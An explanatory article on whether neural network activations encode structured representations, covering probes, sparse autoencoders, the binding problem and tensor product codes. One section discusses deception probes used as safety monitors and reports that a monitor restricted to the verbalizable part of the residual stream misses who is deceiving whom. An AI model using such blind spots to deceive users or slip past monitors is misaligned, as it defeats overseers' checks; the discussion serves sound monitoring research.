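# Testing whether neural network activations encode structured representations

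## What activations are and why word order is a problem for them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of trained networks, have found many single properties in activations, such as how favourable a film review is, the latitude of a city, and whether a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. It is harder to tell whether activations can hold a structured representation, one whose parts have positions, so that "cats" is the subject of a sentence and "dogs" its object.

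### How a network produces activations

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation vector for that input, and it goes to the next layer. An activation vector can also be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

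Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token position has its own activation vector at each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the running vector at a position, called the residual stream, as a memory that all the layers share. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. At the first layer, the stream encodes little beyond which token is there. By the last layer, multiplying the stream by one fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token. Between positions, information is carried by components called attention heads, so the vector at one word can encode facts about its neighbours.

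Qwen3.6-27B, one of three models examined in *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), has 64 layers. Each layer produces a vector of 5,120 numbers for every token, so a ten-token sentence produces 640 vectors.

Most of these models also process text from left to right, so the vector at a token can hold information about only that token and earlier ones. A single vector for a whole sentence therefore has to come from the end of the sentence, often the full stop. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, analysed language models at the full stop because earlier studies had found that the vector there captures the content of the preceding sentence. Word order becomes a problem when one vector has to hold the whole sentence, because the words no longer have separate positions as they do at the input.

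### Features, and two tools for finding them

A feature is a property that a network represents, though nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the term. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions and commits to none. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) uses the word broadly, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in activations or to change by altering the activations.

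Features usually correspond to directions in activation space. A direction is a way of moving through that space, regardless of distance. In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so that step can be treated as a gender direction.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that a network represents features as directions and that an activation vector is their weighted sum,

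*a* = *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where *d*₁ is the direction for feature 1 and *x*₁ is how strongly that feature is active. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, on which all features work this way, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version has counterexamples (GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle), and the weak one is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the awkward feature was not among the "some". Their remedy is to state the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer, on a named set of data.

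In superposition, a vector represents more features than it has dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can represent more features by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks represented only the two most important features when all five were always active, but more than two when each feature was rarely active.

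To find out whether an activation vector encodes a known property, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the vector. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score. Its success depends on which labels its designer chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%, because the network had encoded the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

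A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the dictionary to see what each entry, or feature, responds to. Researchers used an SAE to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. For each activation vector, an SAE gives a list of features with their strengths.

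### The binding problem

A list is a poor way to record a sentence. Suppose that a network coded each word as two numbers, with "cats" as (1, 2), "chase" as (3, 0) and "dogs" as (−1, 1), and coded a sentence as the sum of its words:

cats chase dogs: (1, 2) + (3, 0) + (−1, 1) = (3, 3)

dogs chase cats: (−1, 1) + (3, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 3)

The two sentences mean different things but get the same vector. This would happen with any choice of numbers, and with five thousand dimensions instead of two, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A later layer that receives only this vector can't recover the difference, because its input is the same for both sentences and so its output must be too.

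The sentence pair comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026). They point out that the same problem arises wherever arrangement matters, as in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and logic, where "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P". In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the example of adding a duck vector to a capybara vector. The sum represents a scene that contains both animals, but not which of them is sitting on the other. They call this picture of activations a "bag of features". *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) gives an example with adjectives, in which a smart girl sees a gray elephant. A sum of word vectors cannot represent that "gray" describes the elephant and not the girl.

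The sum lacks binding, a link between each element and its place. In "the subject is cats", "cats" is called a filler and "subject" is the role it occupies. The code has to record which filler goes with which role, or which attribute goes with which entity. The binding problem is the question of how a neural network could do this. The term comes from cognitive science, where the network is normally the brain. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) applied it to artificial networks and argued that the problem explains why they fail to develop symbolic processing on their own.

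Trained networks do more than add up words, at least on small tasks. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies scored 100% on lists outside their training data, which would be impossible if the vector held the letters without their order.

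The simplest way to make the sum reflect word order is to give each word a separate direction for each role. "Cats chase dogs" then becomes the sum of cats-as-subject, chase-as-verb and dogs-as-object, which differs from the sum for "dogs chase cats". Each term is a pair feature, a single feature for one filler in one role that isn't built from smaller parts. McCoy and colleagues doubt that large language models work this way, because the models would need a separate feature for every combination of word and position. The alternatives, such as tensor products, build the code for a pair from separate codes for the filler and the role.

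### Behaviour, information and structure

Saying that a network "knows" who chased whom can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The network may behave as if it grasped the sentence's structure, its activations may carry information about that structure, or the activations may themselves be structured.

Behaviour is the easiest to observe, because one can ask the model who did the chasing. But a model can answer correctly for the wrong reason. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives a cautionary example from animal psychology. Experimenters showed animals a pair of items that were either alike or different, and had them choose another pair with the same relation. Some animals succeeded, and researchers at first took this as evidence that they understood "same" and "different". Further experiments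 showed that certain species were responding to how much variety a set of items contained.

A model can also give a wrong answer when its activations contain the information needed for the right one. CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, so that a matching image and caption should lie close together. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave it pictures of two objects and had it choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "a blue square and an orange triangle" for an orange square and a blue triangle. Its accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.56 on three sets of images, which is close to chance. Yet linear probes applied to the image vector alone, or to the caption vector alone, identified the attribute of a given object with an accuracy of 0.95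 to 1.00, so the vectors contained information that the comparison between image and caption failed to use.

Guessing among eight colours would give a probe a score of 0.12, but a vector that listed only the two colours in the scene would let it be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to register attributes without tying them to objects, and probes on those encoders scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. The evidence for binding is therefore stronger for CLIP's image vectors than for its text vectors, where probes score about 15 points higher than on the encoders trained without binding.

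For language models, the evidence that activations contain information about who did what to whom once looked much weaker. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, inspected activations because asking a model a question also tests whether it understands the question. They compared the vector for a sentence like "the lawyer saved the author" with the vectors for the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles, and "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. People rated sentences with the same roles as more similar, but in four language models the vectors were more similar when the sentences had the same grammatical form. The researchers found little sign of roles in any subset of the vectors' numbers, although some attention heads did track them. The models dated from 2018 to 2023 and were small by present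 standards. Dawlah and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models and found that a linear probe could identify which of two people was the agent from the vector at the end of the sentence. Its accuracy was about 0.98 on noun pairs that were in its training data.

A vector can also contain information that the network doesn't use. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a representation has formed, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention, in which researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes to match.

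Showing that a network holds and uses information doesn't show that the information is structured. Suppose a model stored "cats chase dogs" as three features, each pairing a word with its role, such as cats-as-subject. The model could answer every question about the chase, a probe could read off the subject without error, and altering cats-as-subject would change the answers. But the representation would still be a list of features, because cats-as-subject and cats-as-object would be as unrelated as any other two features, and nothing in the vector would represent "cats" independently of its role.

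### Why it matters for monitoring

Probes began as a diagnostic tool, but developers now also use them as safety monitors to catch dangerous requests or signs of deception in a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this shift. *Position* (2026) stress-tested deception probes and found that they often fired when a model was only reciting or translating a deceptive line. Word order is a separate problem. Dawlah and colleagues give the example "the model plans to deceive the user". Swapping the two nouns keeps the same concepts but makes the user the deceiver and the model the target. Gurnee and colleagues have proposed auditing models through a small part of the residual stream whose contents translate readily into words. Their method returns a ranked list of words, and a list containing "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" fits both sentences. When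 Dawlah and colleagues trained their probe on that part of the stream alone, its accuracy at naming the agent fell from about 0.98 to about 0.58. A randomly chosen part of the same size did slightly better, and guessing gives 0.50. The models had encoded who was doing what to whom, but a monitor confined to the readable part would have missed it.

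## Ways a vector could encode a structure

A vector can distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" in many ways, some of which involve no structure. At one extreme, a network could give each sentence its own code, unrelated to any other. At the other, it could compute the code for "cats as subject" from separate codes for "cats" and "subject". These schemes would produce different activations, but two seemingly decisive tests, checking for additive analogies and fitting a formula, can fail to distinguish them.

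### Local and distributed codes

Researchers often sort neural codes into local and distributed ones. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the range with coloured shapes. Olah (2023) used the same examples in *Distributed Representations* to argue that "distributed" covers two different ideas. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

A local code has one neuron for every coloured shape, sixteen in all. It represents a red circle beside a blue square by turning on two neurons. A neuron in a later layer can respond to any selection of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. A linear probe could detect "red" by weighting the four neurons for red shapes, although nothing in the code represents red on its own.

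A compositional code needs only eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and an object turns on one of each. The same neuron represents red whatever the shape. But the code runs into the binding problem, because a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a blue circle beside a red square.

A dense code needs only four neurons to represent sixteen objects, because four neurons that are each either on or off can form sixteen patterns. Each object is assigned an arbitrary pattern, so the patterns for a red circle and a red square may have nothing in common, and a linear probe usually can't identify an object's colour.

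For Olah, the compositional code is distributed because it spreads an object over several meaningful features, and the dense code is distributed because of superposition. A network can mix the two strategies, but using more of one leaves less room in the vector for the other. In Thorpe's example of a mixed code, neurons A and B together might represent green, and neurons D and E might represent square. A code can also be distributed in a trivial sense, because rotating a local code spreads every feature over many neurons without changing the geometry. So the number of neurons involved in a representation is weak evidence about whether it has parts. A rotated code with one direction per coloured shape would look distributed at every neuron but still represent "red circle" as a single item, with no separate parts for red and circle.

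### Adding up features

A sentence code with one unit per whole object would need a separate unit for every sentence. Adding up parts is more economical. The simplest sum is a bag of one-place features,

*h* = *v*(cats) + *v*(chase) + *v*(dogs),

which loses the word order. A sum of pair features keeps it:

*h* = *p*(cats, subject) + *p*(chase, verb) + *p*(dogs, object).

Here *p* is a lookup table whose vectors can be anything, as long as they differ enough for later layers to distinguish them.

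The oldest version of this code represents each pair with a unit instead of a direction. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) gives the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English from seven letters at a time. Its input had a separate pool of units for each position, with one unit per letter in each pool. Smolensky had raised three objections to such designs in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987). They need as many units as there are elements times positions, and most of the units are idle at any moment. They also have a rigid limit on length, and they give similar elements unrelated codes.

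Superposition eases the first objection, but the third applies to any arbitrary table of pair features.

### Binding with matrices

Matrix binding computes the code for a pair instead of looking it up. Each role has its own matrix, which multiplies the filler's vector. For an ordered pair (*x*, *y*), Wattenberg and Viégas write the code as

*r* = *Ax* + *By*.

Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs be (0, 1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. If *A* leaves a vector unchanged and *B* doubles it, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1) + (2, 0) = (2, 1).

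In larger spaces, random rotations work better than doubling. They map a feature *v* to two directions, *Av* and *Bv*, that are almost at right angles, so a later layer can detect each one separately. This adds some interference, because the vector must hold twice as many directions.

Each matrix acts as a slot for a filler. NETtalk's slots were separate blocks of units, like registers in a computer, but under matrix binding the slots can overlap. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that an attention head does something similar when it multiplies what it copies from another token by a fixed matrix. The match is inexact, partly because one head's matrix preserves only a small part of the vector, and partly because different heads may not write in directions that are easy to separate.

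The scheme also works for trees. If a parent node's code is *M*₁*c*₁ + *M*₂*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the codes of its two children, then applying this formula repeatedly gives each position in the tree its own product of matrices.

Matrix binding predicts that, if *A* is invertible, the single matrix *BA*⁻¹ turns every word's subject code into its object code. An arbitrary table of pair features doesn't predict this. Researchers could estimate the matrix from some words and test it on others. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this kind of search among the features that sparse autoencoders find, where *Av* and *Bv* would appear as duplicates of one concept.

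### Tensor products

A tensor product representation (TPR) gives the roles vectors of their own. Smolensky began work on it as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks were fundamentally inadequate for representing structure. The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* of a filler vector and a role vector is the table of all products of an entry of *f* with an entry of *r*. The code for a structure is the sum of these tables:

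*h* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

If the entries of the filler and role vectors have meanings, the cells do too. For example, if one filler entry represents animals and one role entry represents agents, the cell that combines them represents an animal that is an agent.

For example, suppose cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), as before, and subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). The rows below correspond to the filler's entries and the columns to the role's.

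```
cats ⊗ subject   +   dogs ⊗ object   =   cats chase dogs
     1  0                 0  0                 1  0
     0  0                 1  1                 1  1

dogs ⊗ subject   +   cats ⊗ object   =   dogs chase cats
     0  0                 1  1                 1  1
     1  0                 0  0                 1  0
```

The two sentences get different matrices. To find out who is doing the chasing, one multiplies the matrix by an unbinding vector, which has a dot product of 1 with the wanted role and 0 with every other. For the subject that vector is (1, −1), because (1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Taking the dot product of each row with (1, −1) gives:

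cats chase dogs: (1 − 0, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which is cats

dogs chase cats: (1 − 1, 1 − 0) = (0, 1), which is dogs

The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1), which returns dogs for the first sentence and cats for the second. Multiplying the first matrix by the subject's own vector, (1, 0), gives (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs, because the subject and object vectors overlap. A role's own vector works for unbinding only when the role vectors are at right angles.

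Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Adding a third role, verb = (0, 1), would break this condition, since object = subject + verb. The dot product of the verb role with (1, −1) is −1, so unbinding the subject would return cats minus chase. Two-dimensional role vectors can't keep three roles fully separate. A TPR with too many roles gradually becomes noisier. Smolensky considered this an advantage over separate blocks of units, which work perfectly until they are full and then fail completely. Zhang and McCoy avoided the noise in their experiments by using role vectors with more dimensions than there were roles.

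A network's activations are lists of numbers, so a TPR needs a further step before anyone can compare it with them. Writing the rows of the table end to end would give a list, but often one of the wrong length. A layer with 127 numbers, for example, corresponds to no useful table, because 127 is prime. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a linearly transformed TPR,

*h* = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*,

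in which the matrix *W* can stretch, rotate or compress the table and *b* is a constant vector. The formula describes the finished vector. It makes no claim that the network computes tensor products on the way, and most networks have no component that does.

For any one role, this formula multiplies the filler by a fixed matrix, so a TPR is a kind of matrix binding. When the role vectors have fewer dimensions than there are roles, the matrices for different roles are weighted sums of a smaller shared set of matrices. Roles with similar vectors then have similar matrices, which would help a network apply what it learned about one role to another.

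### Holographic and binary codes

A tensor product of two vectors with 1,000 entries each has a million entries. Several related proposals, known together as vector-symbolic architectures, also multiply fillers by roles but keep the result to a fixed size. Holographic reduced representations do this with circular convolution, which sums the matrix of products along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. For a two-by-two matrix, it adds the top left entry to the bottom right, and the top right to the bottom left. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" shrinks to (2, 1) and the one for "dogs chase cats" to (1, 2). In general, *n*² products become *n* sums, from which a later step can recover the filler approximately.

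Binary codes use strings of 0s and 1s. In one version that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, the string *r* = *x* ⊕ *P*(*y*) encodes the pair *x* and *y*, where *P* shuffles the entries of *y* and ⊕ records a 1 wherever the two strings differ. Applying ⊕ again with *P*(*y*) recovers *x*. The method is exact for one pair, but storing and decoding many pairs requires extremely long strings.

Adding along diagonals is a linear operation, so a holographic code is a linearly transformed TPR with a particular choice of *W*. McCoy and colleagues note that the same holds for all the major vector-symbolic codes. A network that used any of them would pass a test for TPRs, so passing wouldn't show which one it used. They accept this because their hypothesis concerns what these codes share, which is that they bind fillers to roles by multiplication and combine the results by addition.

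### Binding by reference

A transformer has a vector for every token, so it doesn't have to put a filler and its role in the same vector. It could bind them by reference, as computer programs often do. One way is a pointer. The vector at token *i* becomes

*t*ᵢ + *Ap*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ encodes the position of another token, *j*, and the matrix *A* marks the relation between them. The vector says where to find the related word without repeating what the word is. Another way is a shared label, like the customer number that links two tables in a database. Two tokens belong together if some matrix *A* extracts nearly the same label from both, so that *At*ᵢ ≈ *At*ⱼ. Experiments on language models have found signs of both mechanisms.

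If vectors encode structure by reference, some of the structure can't be seen in any single vector. The labels could be almost random from one text to the next, as long as different labels in the same text are far enough apart. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that a probe or a learned dictionary may find no useful signal in such labels. The natural test is to compare the vectors of two tokens, or to swap their labels and see whether the model's answers change.

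### What additive analogies can show

The pattern king − man + woman ≈ queen has a counterpart for whole sentences, in which replacing "birds" with "cats" as the subject always shifts the vector by the same amount. This happens in every code that adds up filler-role pairs, so it isn't enough to show that the network builds sentences from reusable parts.

To see why, let *p* be any table of pair vectors, even one filled with random numbers, and let *h* be the sum of a sentence's pair vectors plus a constant. Then

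*h*(cats chase dogs) − *h*(birds chase dogs) = *p*(cats, subject) − *p*(birds, subject).

The verb, the object and the constant cancel. They would cancel in the same way if the object were "mice", so

*h*(cats chase dogs) − *h*(birds chase dogs) + *h*(birds chase mice) = *h*(cats chase mice).

The argument does not depend on how the table was produced. A tensor product gives constant offsets, and so does a list of unrelated pair features. Zhang and McCoy derived the offsets from tensor product representations (TPRs) and found them in small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers, where the analogy identified the right sequence 99.2% of the time. This is good evidence against a code with an unrelated vector for each whole sequence, but it does not favor a TPR over pair features.

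Analogies can still help to identify the roles. McCoy and colleagues give the equation

*h*(Q M Z) − *h*(Q S) + *h*(V S) = *h*(V M Z),

which holds if roles count from the left. If they count from the right, Q is third from last in the first list and second from last in the second, so its two terms don't cancel.

### When a close fit shows systematic binding

A linearly transformed TPR can always fit a set of pair vectors if its filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, even when the pairs are unrelated. Fitting one to a network's activations is therefore a less demanding test than it may seem, even though the fit has to build every pair's vector from shared filler and role vectors.

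The worked example already has enough. Written as lists, its four tensor products are:

cats ⊗ subject = (1, 0, 0, 0)

cats ⊗ object = (1, 1, 0, 0)

dogs ⊗ subject = (0, 0, 1, 0)

dogs ⊗ object = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Suppose a network uses four arbitrary pair vectors, and let *w*₁ to *w*₄ be the columns of *W*. Multiplying *W* by the first list gives *w*₁, so we set *w*₁ = *p*(cats, subject). The second list gives *w*₁ + *w*₂, so we set *w*₂ = *p*(cats, object) − *p*(cats, subject). The other two columns follow in the same way from the vectors for dogs. The TPR then reproduces all four pair vectors exactly.

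In the general case, each filler and each role gets a vector with a single 1 in its own position. The tensor product of a filler and a role then has a single 1, in a cell that no other pair uses. *W* has a column for each cell, so copying each pair's vector into the matching column reproduces the whole table. This requires as many filler dimensions as fillers and as many role dimensions as roles, and *W* is then just the list of pair features. McCoy and colleagues describe the same problem.

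There are two ways around this problem. One is to use fewer dimensions, so that different pairs have to share columns of *W*. A close fit is then possible only if the pair vectors have regularities that the TPR can match. The other is to withhold some pairs while fitting the TPR and test whether it predicts them. If the network uses a pair-feature code and "dogs" never occurs as an object during fitting, the other pairs' vectors contain no information about the missing one. McCoy and colleagues checked this on networks they built with random pair vectors. A TPR approximated those networks well on the pairs used for fitting but failed on the withheld pairs. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a TPR with a free column for every pair may fail on withheld pairs even when the network binds systematically.

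Two published TPRs had enough dimensions to reproduce any table of pair vectors, so a close match would not by itself show systematic binding. For lists of nouns, McCoy and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors for 300 nouns and 100-dimensional vectors for 12 roles. For subject-verb-object sentences, Zhang and McCoy used at least 128 dimensions for 82 words, and four for three roles. Using more role dimensions than roles makes unbinding exact, but it also means that the role vectors no longer limit which tables the TPR can reproduce. The fits to OpenAI's model GPT-OSS were more restrictive. For sentences that the model had to turn into the passive, McCoy and colleagues used only 50 dimensions for 1,130 roles.

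### How many vectors each code needs

To weigh the objection that there are too many pair features, suppose that a network distinguishes 20 roles and 50,000 words.

| Code | Formula | What the network has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per whole object | a separate code for each sentence | 125 trillion codes for three-word sentences alone |
| Bag of one-place features | sum of *v*(*f*) | 50,000 vectors |
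| Pair features | sum of *p*(*f*, *r*) | 1,000,000 vectors |
| Matrix binding | sum of *A*ᵣ*f* | 50,000 vectors and 20 matrices |
| Linearly transformed TPR | *W*(sum of *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b* | 50,020 vectors, one shared matrix and a constant |
| Holographic code | sum of circular convolutions of *f* and *r* | 50,020 vectors |
| Pointers | *t* + *A*ᵣ*p* | 50,000 word vectors, one vector per position and 20 matrices |

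The matrices also have to be stored, so counting individual numbers gives a fairer comparison. With activation vectors of 5,120 numbers, the size in Qwen3.6-27B, a million pair features take about 5.1 billion numbers. A TPR with 100 filler dimensions and 20 role dimensions takes about 15 million, most of them in *W*. With 50,000 filler dimensions, *W* alone would have 5.1 billion numbers and could hold the whole table of pair features.

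Five billion numbers would be about a fifth of that model's 27 billion weights, which is large but possible, and a network could skip pairs that never occur. With 1,130 roles, however, a full table would contain 56.5 million vectors and 289 billion numbers, over ten times the number of weights in the model. McCoy and colleagues' size argument against pair features is therefore much stronger if a network divides its roles finely, and nobody knows in advance how finely it does.

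Systematic binding reduces what a network has to learn. The network can construct the code for cats-as-object from what it has learned about cats in other roles and about other objects, whereas a network that uses pair features must learn that code from sentences in which cats are the object. Systematic binding doesn't save room in the activation vector, since a million pairs still need a million distinguishable codes.

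## Criteria for calling a representation structured

A pair-feature code and a tensor product can carry the same information about who chased whom. Whether both count as structured depends on the criterion. The basic criterion concerns constituents, the parts of a representation that stand for parts of what it represents. An activation vector has constituent structure if the parts and relations of the content correspond to parts and relations in the vector, in a way that preserves how the parts combine. For three-word sentences, this means that one operation *C* and one vector for each word give the code for every sentence:

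*h*(cats chase dogs) = *C*(*v*(cats), *v*(chase), *v*(dogs))

*h*(dogs chase cats) = *C*(*v*(dogs), *v*(chase), *v*(cats))

Even an arbitrary list of sentence codes meets this criterion. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to strengthen it, but they disagree about which codes should qualify.

### Isomorphism and homomorphism

A homomorphism is a mapping from one set to another that preserves the relations or operations on the first. For example, a liquid thermometer maps temperatures to column heights, and a higher temperature never maps to a lower column. An isomorphism must also match the elements of the two sets one to one, with no elements left over in either set.

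Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026) that the one-to-one match some philosophers use to define structural representation is too strict a requirement. Suppose the liquid in a thermometer moves in one-centimetre steps between 0 and 100 centimetres. It has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so no one-to-one match exists. A homomorphism lets many temperatures share a height, and the step size then gives the thermometer's resolution.

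Mallory, who had earlier relied on partial isomorphism, a one-to-one match that can leave some elements out, concedes in *Formats of representation in large language models* that requiring an isomorphism is too strict, but for a different reason. Maley maps temperatures to the heights that represent them. Mallory maps representations to what they represent, so an isomorphism would forbid two representations with the same content, and Mallory sees no reason to rule out such redundancy. A criterion for activations has to allow both redundancy and missing detail. Many vectors can have the same content, since the vector at the end of "cats chase dogs" varies with the text before it, and a vector can also leave out details of what it represents.

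The weaker notion, homomorphism, admits some unwanted cases. If each phrase is represented by the sum of its word vectors, then joining two phrases corresponds to adding their sums. The bag of one-place features is therefore a homomorphism from strings of words to vectors, although it loses word order. A code that gives every string the zero vector is also a homomorphism. Requiring an isomorphism would exclude both. If homomorphism is the criterion, we must also require the mapping to distinguish contents whose difference matters, such as the two sentences about cats and dogs.

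### Why the basic criterion is too weak

Suppose a network stores (7, 2) for "cats chase dogs", (−3, 5) for "dogs chase cats" and a random vector for every other sentence. We can define *C* as the function that takes the vectors for a sentence's words in order and returns the vector stored for that sentence, so it returns (7, 2) for cats, chase and dogs. This function satisfies both equations above, but it has no description shorter than the full list of sentences and their vectors. We can also define a relation that holds between two vectors exactly when one of their sentences reverses the other. Definitions like these make any one-to-one assignment of vectors to sentences an isomorphism.

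Maley gives a physical version in which 0 °C maps to a height of 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. If we define an order on heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, the mapping preserves order. But nobody could read the temperature without a list of which height stands for which temperature.

The principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of an expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Vegner and colleagues note that this principle can also become trivial without a theory of syntax and semantics to restrict it. Researchers have proved a related triviality result for causal abstraction, a method of matching networks to algorithms. Artiga (2026) argues in *Understanding Structural Representations* that, on any reading of structural representation, it is unclear whether it can keep the whole idea of representation from becoming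 trivial, as some philosophers had hoped.

### Limiting how parts combine

Maley's remedy is to allow only natural relations, such as "less than" for temperatures and heights. A rise from 14 to 15 degrees makes the column of liquid in a thermometer taller, but it only changes the digits on a digital display. This restriction rules out the invented order, though Maley admits that homomorphisms based on natural relations are still fairly easy to find.

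For activation vectors, the natural candidates are addition, scaling and matrix multiplication, because the layers of a network compute with them. The criteria must also limit how many numbers a researcher can adjust to make the formula fit, because even with *C* restricted to these operations, a linearly transformed TPR with a free column for every pair can reproduce any table of pair vectors.

Once *C* is restricted, structure can be a matter of degree. Jacob Andreas proposed a measure of this kind, tree reconstruction error, in 2019. The researcher specifies how each input divides into parts and chooses an operation for combining them, such as addition. An algorithm then searches for the part vectors that best reproduce the network's own codes, and the error is the average distance that remains:

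error = average distance between *h*(*x*) and *C*(*v*(part 1), *v*(part 2), …)

If the parts have parts of their own, the formula applies *C* repeatedly, working up the tree. Here are two possible codes for coloured shapes:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| red square | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| blue square | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

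Both codes use the same four vectors, so they distinguish the objects equally well. With addition as *C*, code A has an error of zero when red and circle are both (0, 0), blue is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1). Code B has an error of 0.5, because its second number depends on colour and shape together and no sum can match it. If *C* could be any function, both errors would be zero.

The error also depends on which parts the researcher specifies. If a representation is a sum of features for pairs such as cats-as-subject, the error is zero when the parts are those pairs, but usually large when the parts are words and roles and *C* is simple. A low error therefore supports only the division into parts that the researcher tested.

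### Reusing parts

Pair features lack reusable constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They proposed that this is because the two thoughts share constituents, each of which contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs.

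In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick turned some of Fodor's later conditions on concepts into tests for five image networks. They used images from 18 invented classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either clean or fuzzy edges. To test reuse, they trained linear probes for concepts such as "horizontal" on some classes and tried them on the others. They also removed one concept from the networks' vectors and checked whether probes could still find the other two. The networks passed both tests but failed a third, which required that removing a concept spoil all the answers that depended on it and no others. Lovering and Pavlick thought that better tools for editing the vectors might change this result.

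None of these tests can detect binding. Each class is an unordered conjunction of three properties, so a representation that is only a set of one-place features would pass. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they did not test constituents whose order matters.

### Whether the system uses the structure

A code can preserve relations that nothing in the system uses. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea gives the example of honeybees, which dance to signal where nectar is. More waggles mean a greater distance, so similar dances represent similar distances, and the system would work even for a distance that had never come up while it evolved. But no bee compares two dances, so the relation between them doesn't represent anything. Shea calls such a family of signals organized, and uses "structural representation" for cases where a relation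 between representations itself represents a relation between things.

Shea's example from the brain is place cells in the hippocampus, each of which is active when the animal is at a particular location. When the animal plans a route, these cells fire in chains. One cell activating another represents that their locations are close together, and the brain can find the shortest route by picking the shortest chain.

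Mallory also requires operations that exploit the relations. Attention heads meet this condition because they take dot products between the vectors of different tokens, and the results affect what the network does next. Recurrent networks compress a text into one running vector and have no operation that compares the vectors of separate words. Maley rejects the distinction and counts a thermometer as a structural representation with a single dimension. The dispute is over whether form alone makes a representation structural or whether use matters too. Shea and Mallory's definition is more useful for explaining what a network does, since a relation that only a researcher can detect has no effect on the network's output.

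In a single vector, exploiting structure could mean unbinding, which is recovering the filler of a given role. The weights that unbind the subject of a TPR also work for a word that has never been a subject before. A later layer can also read the subject from features that each represent one role-filler pair, even with a single matrix, but training has to fit that matrix to every pair. The exploitation condition therefore distinguishes TPRs from pair features only if it requires a rule that works for fillers that did not occur in that role during training.

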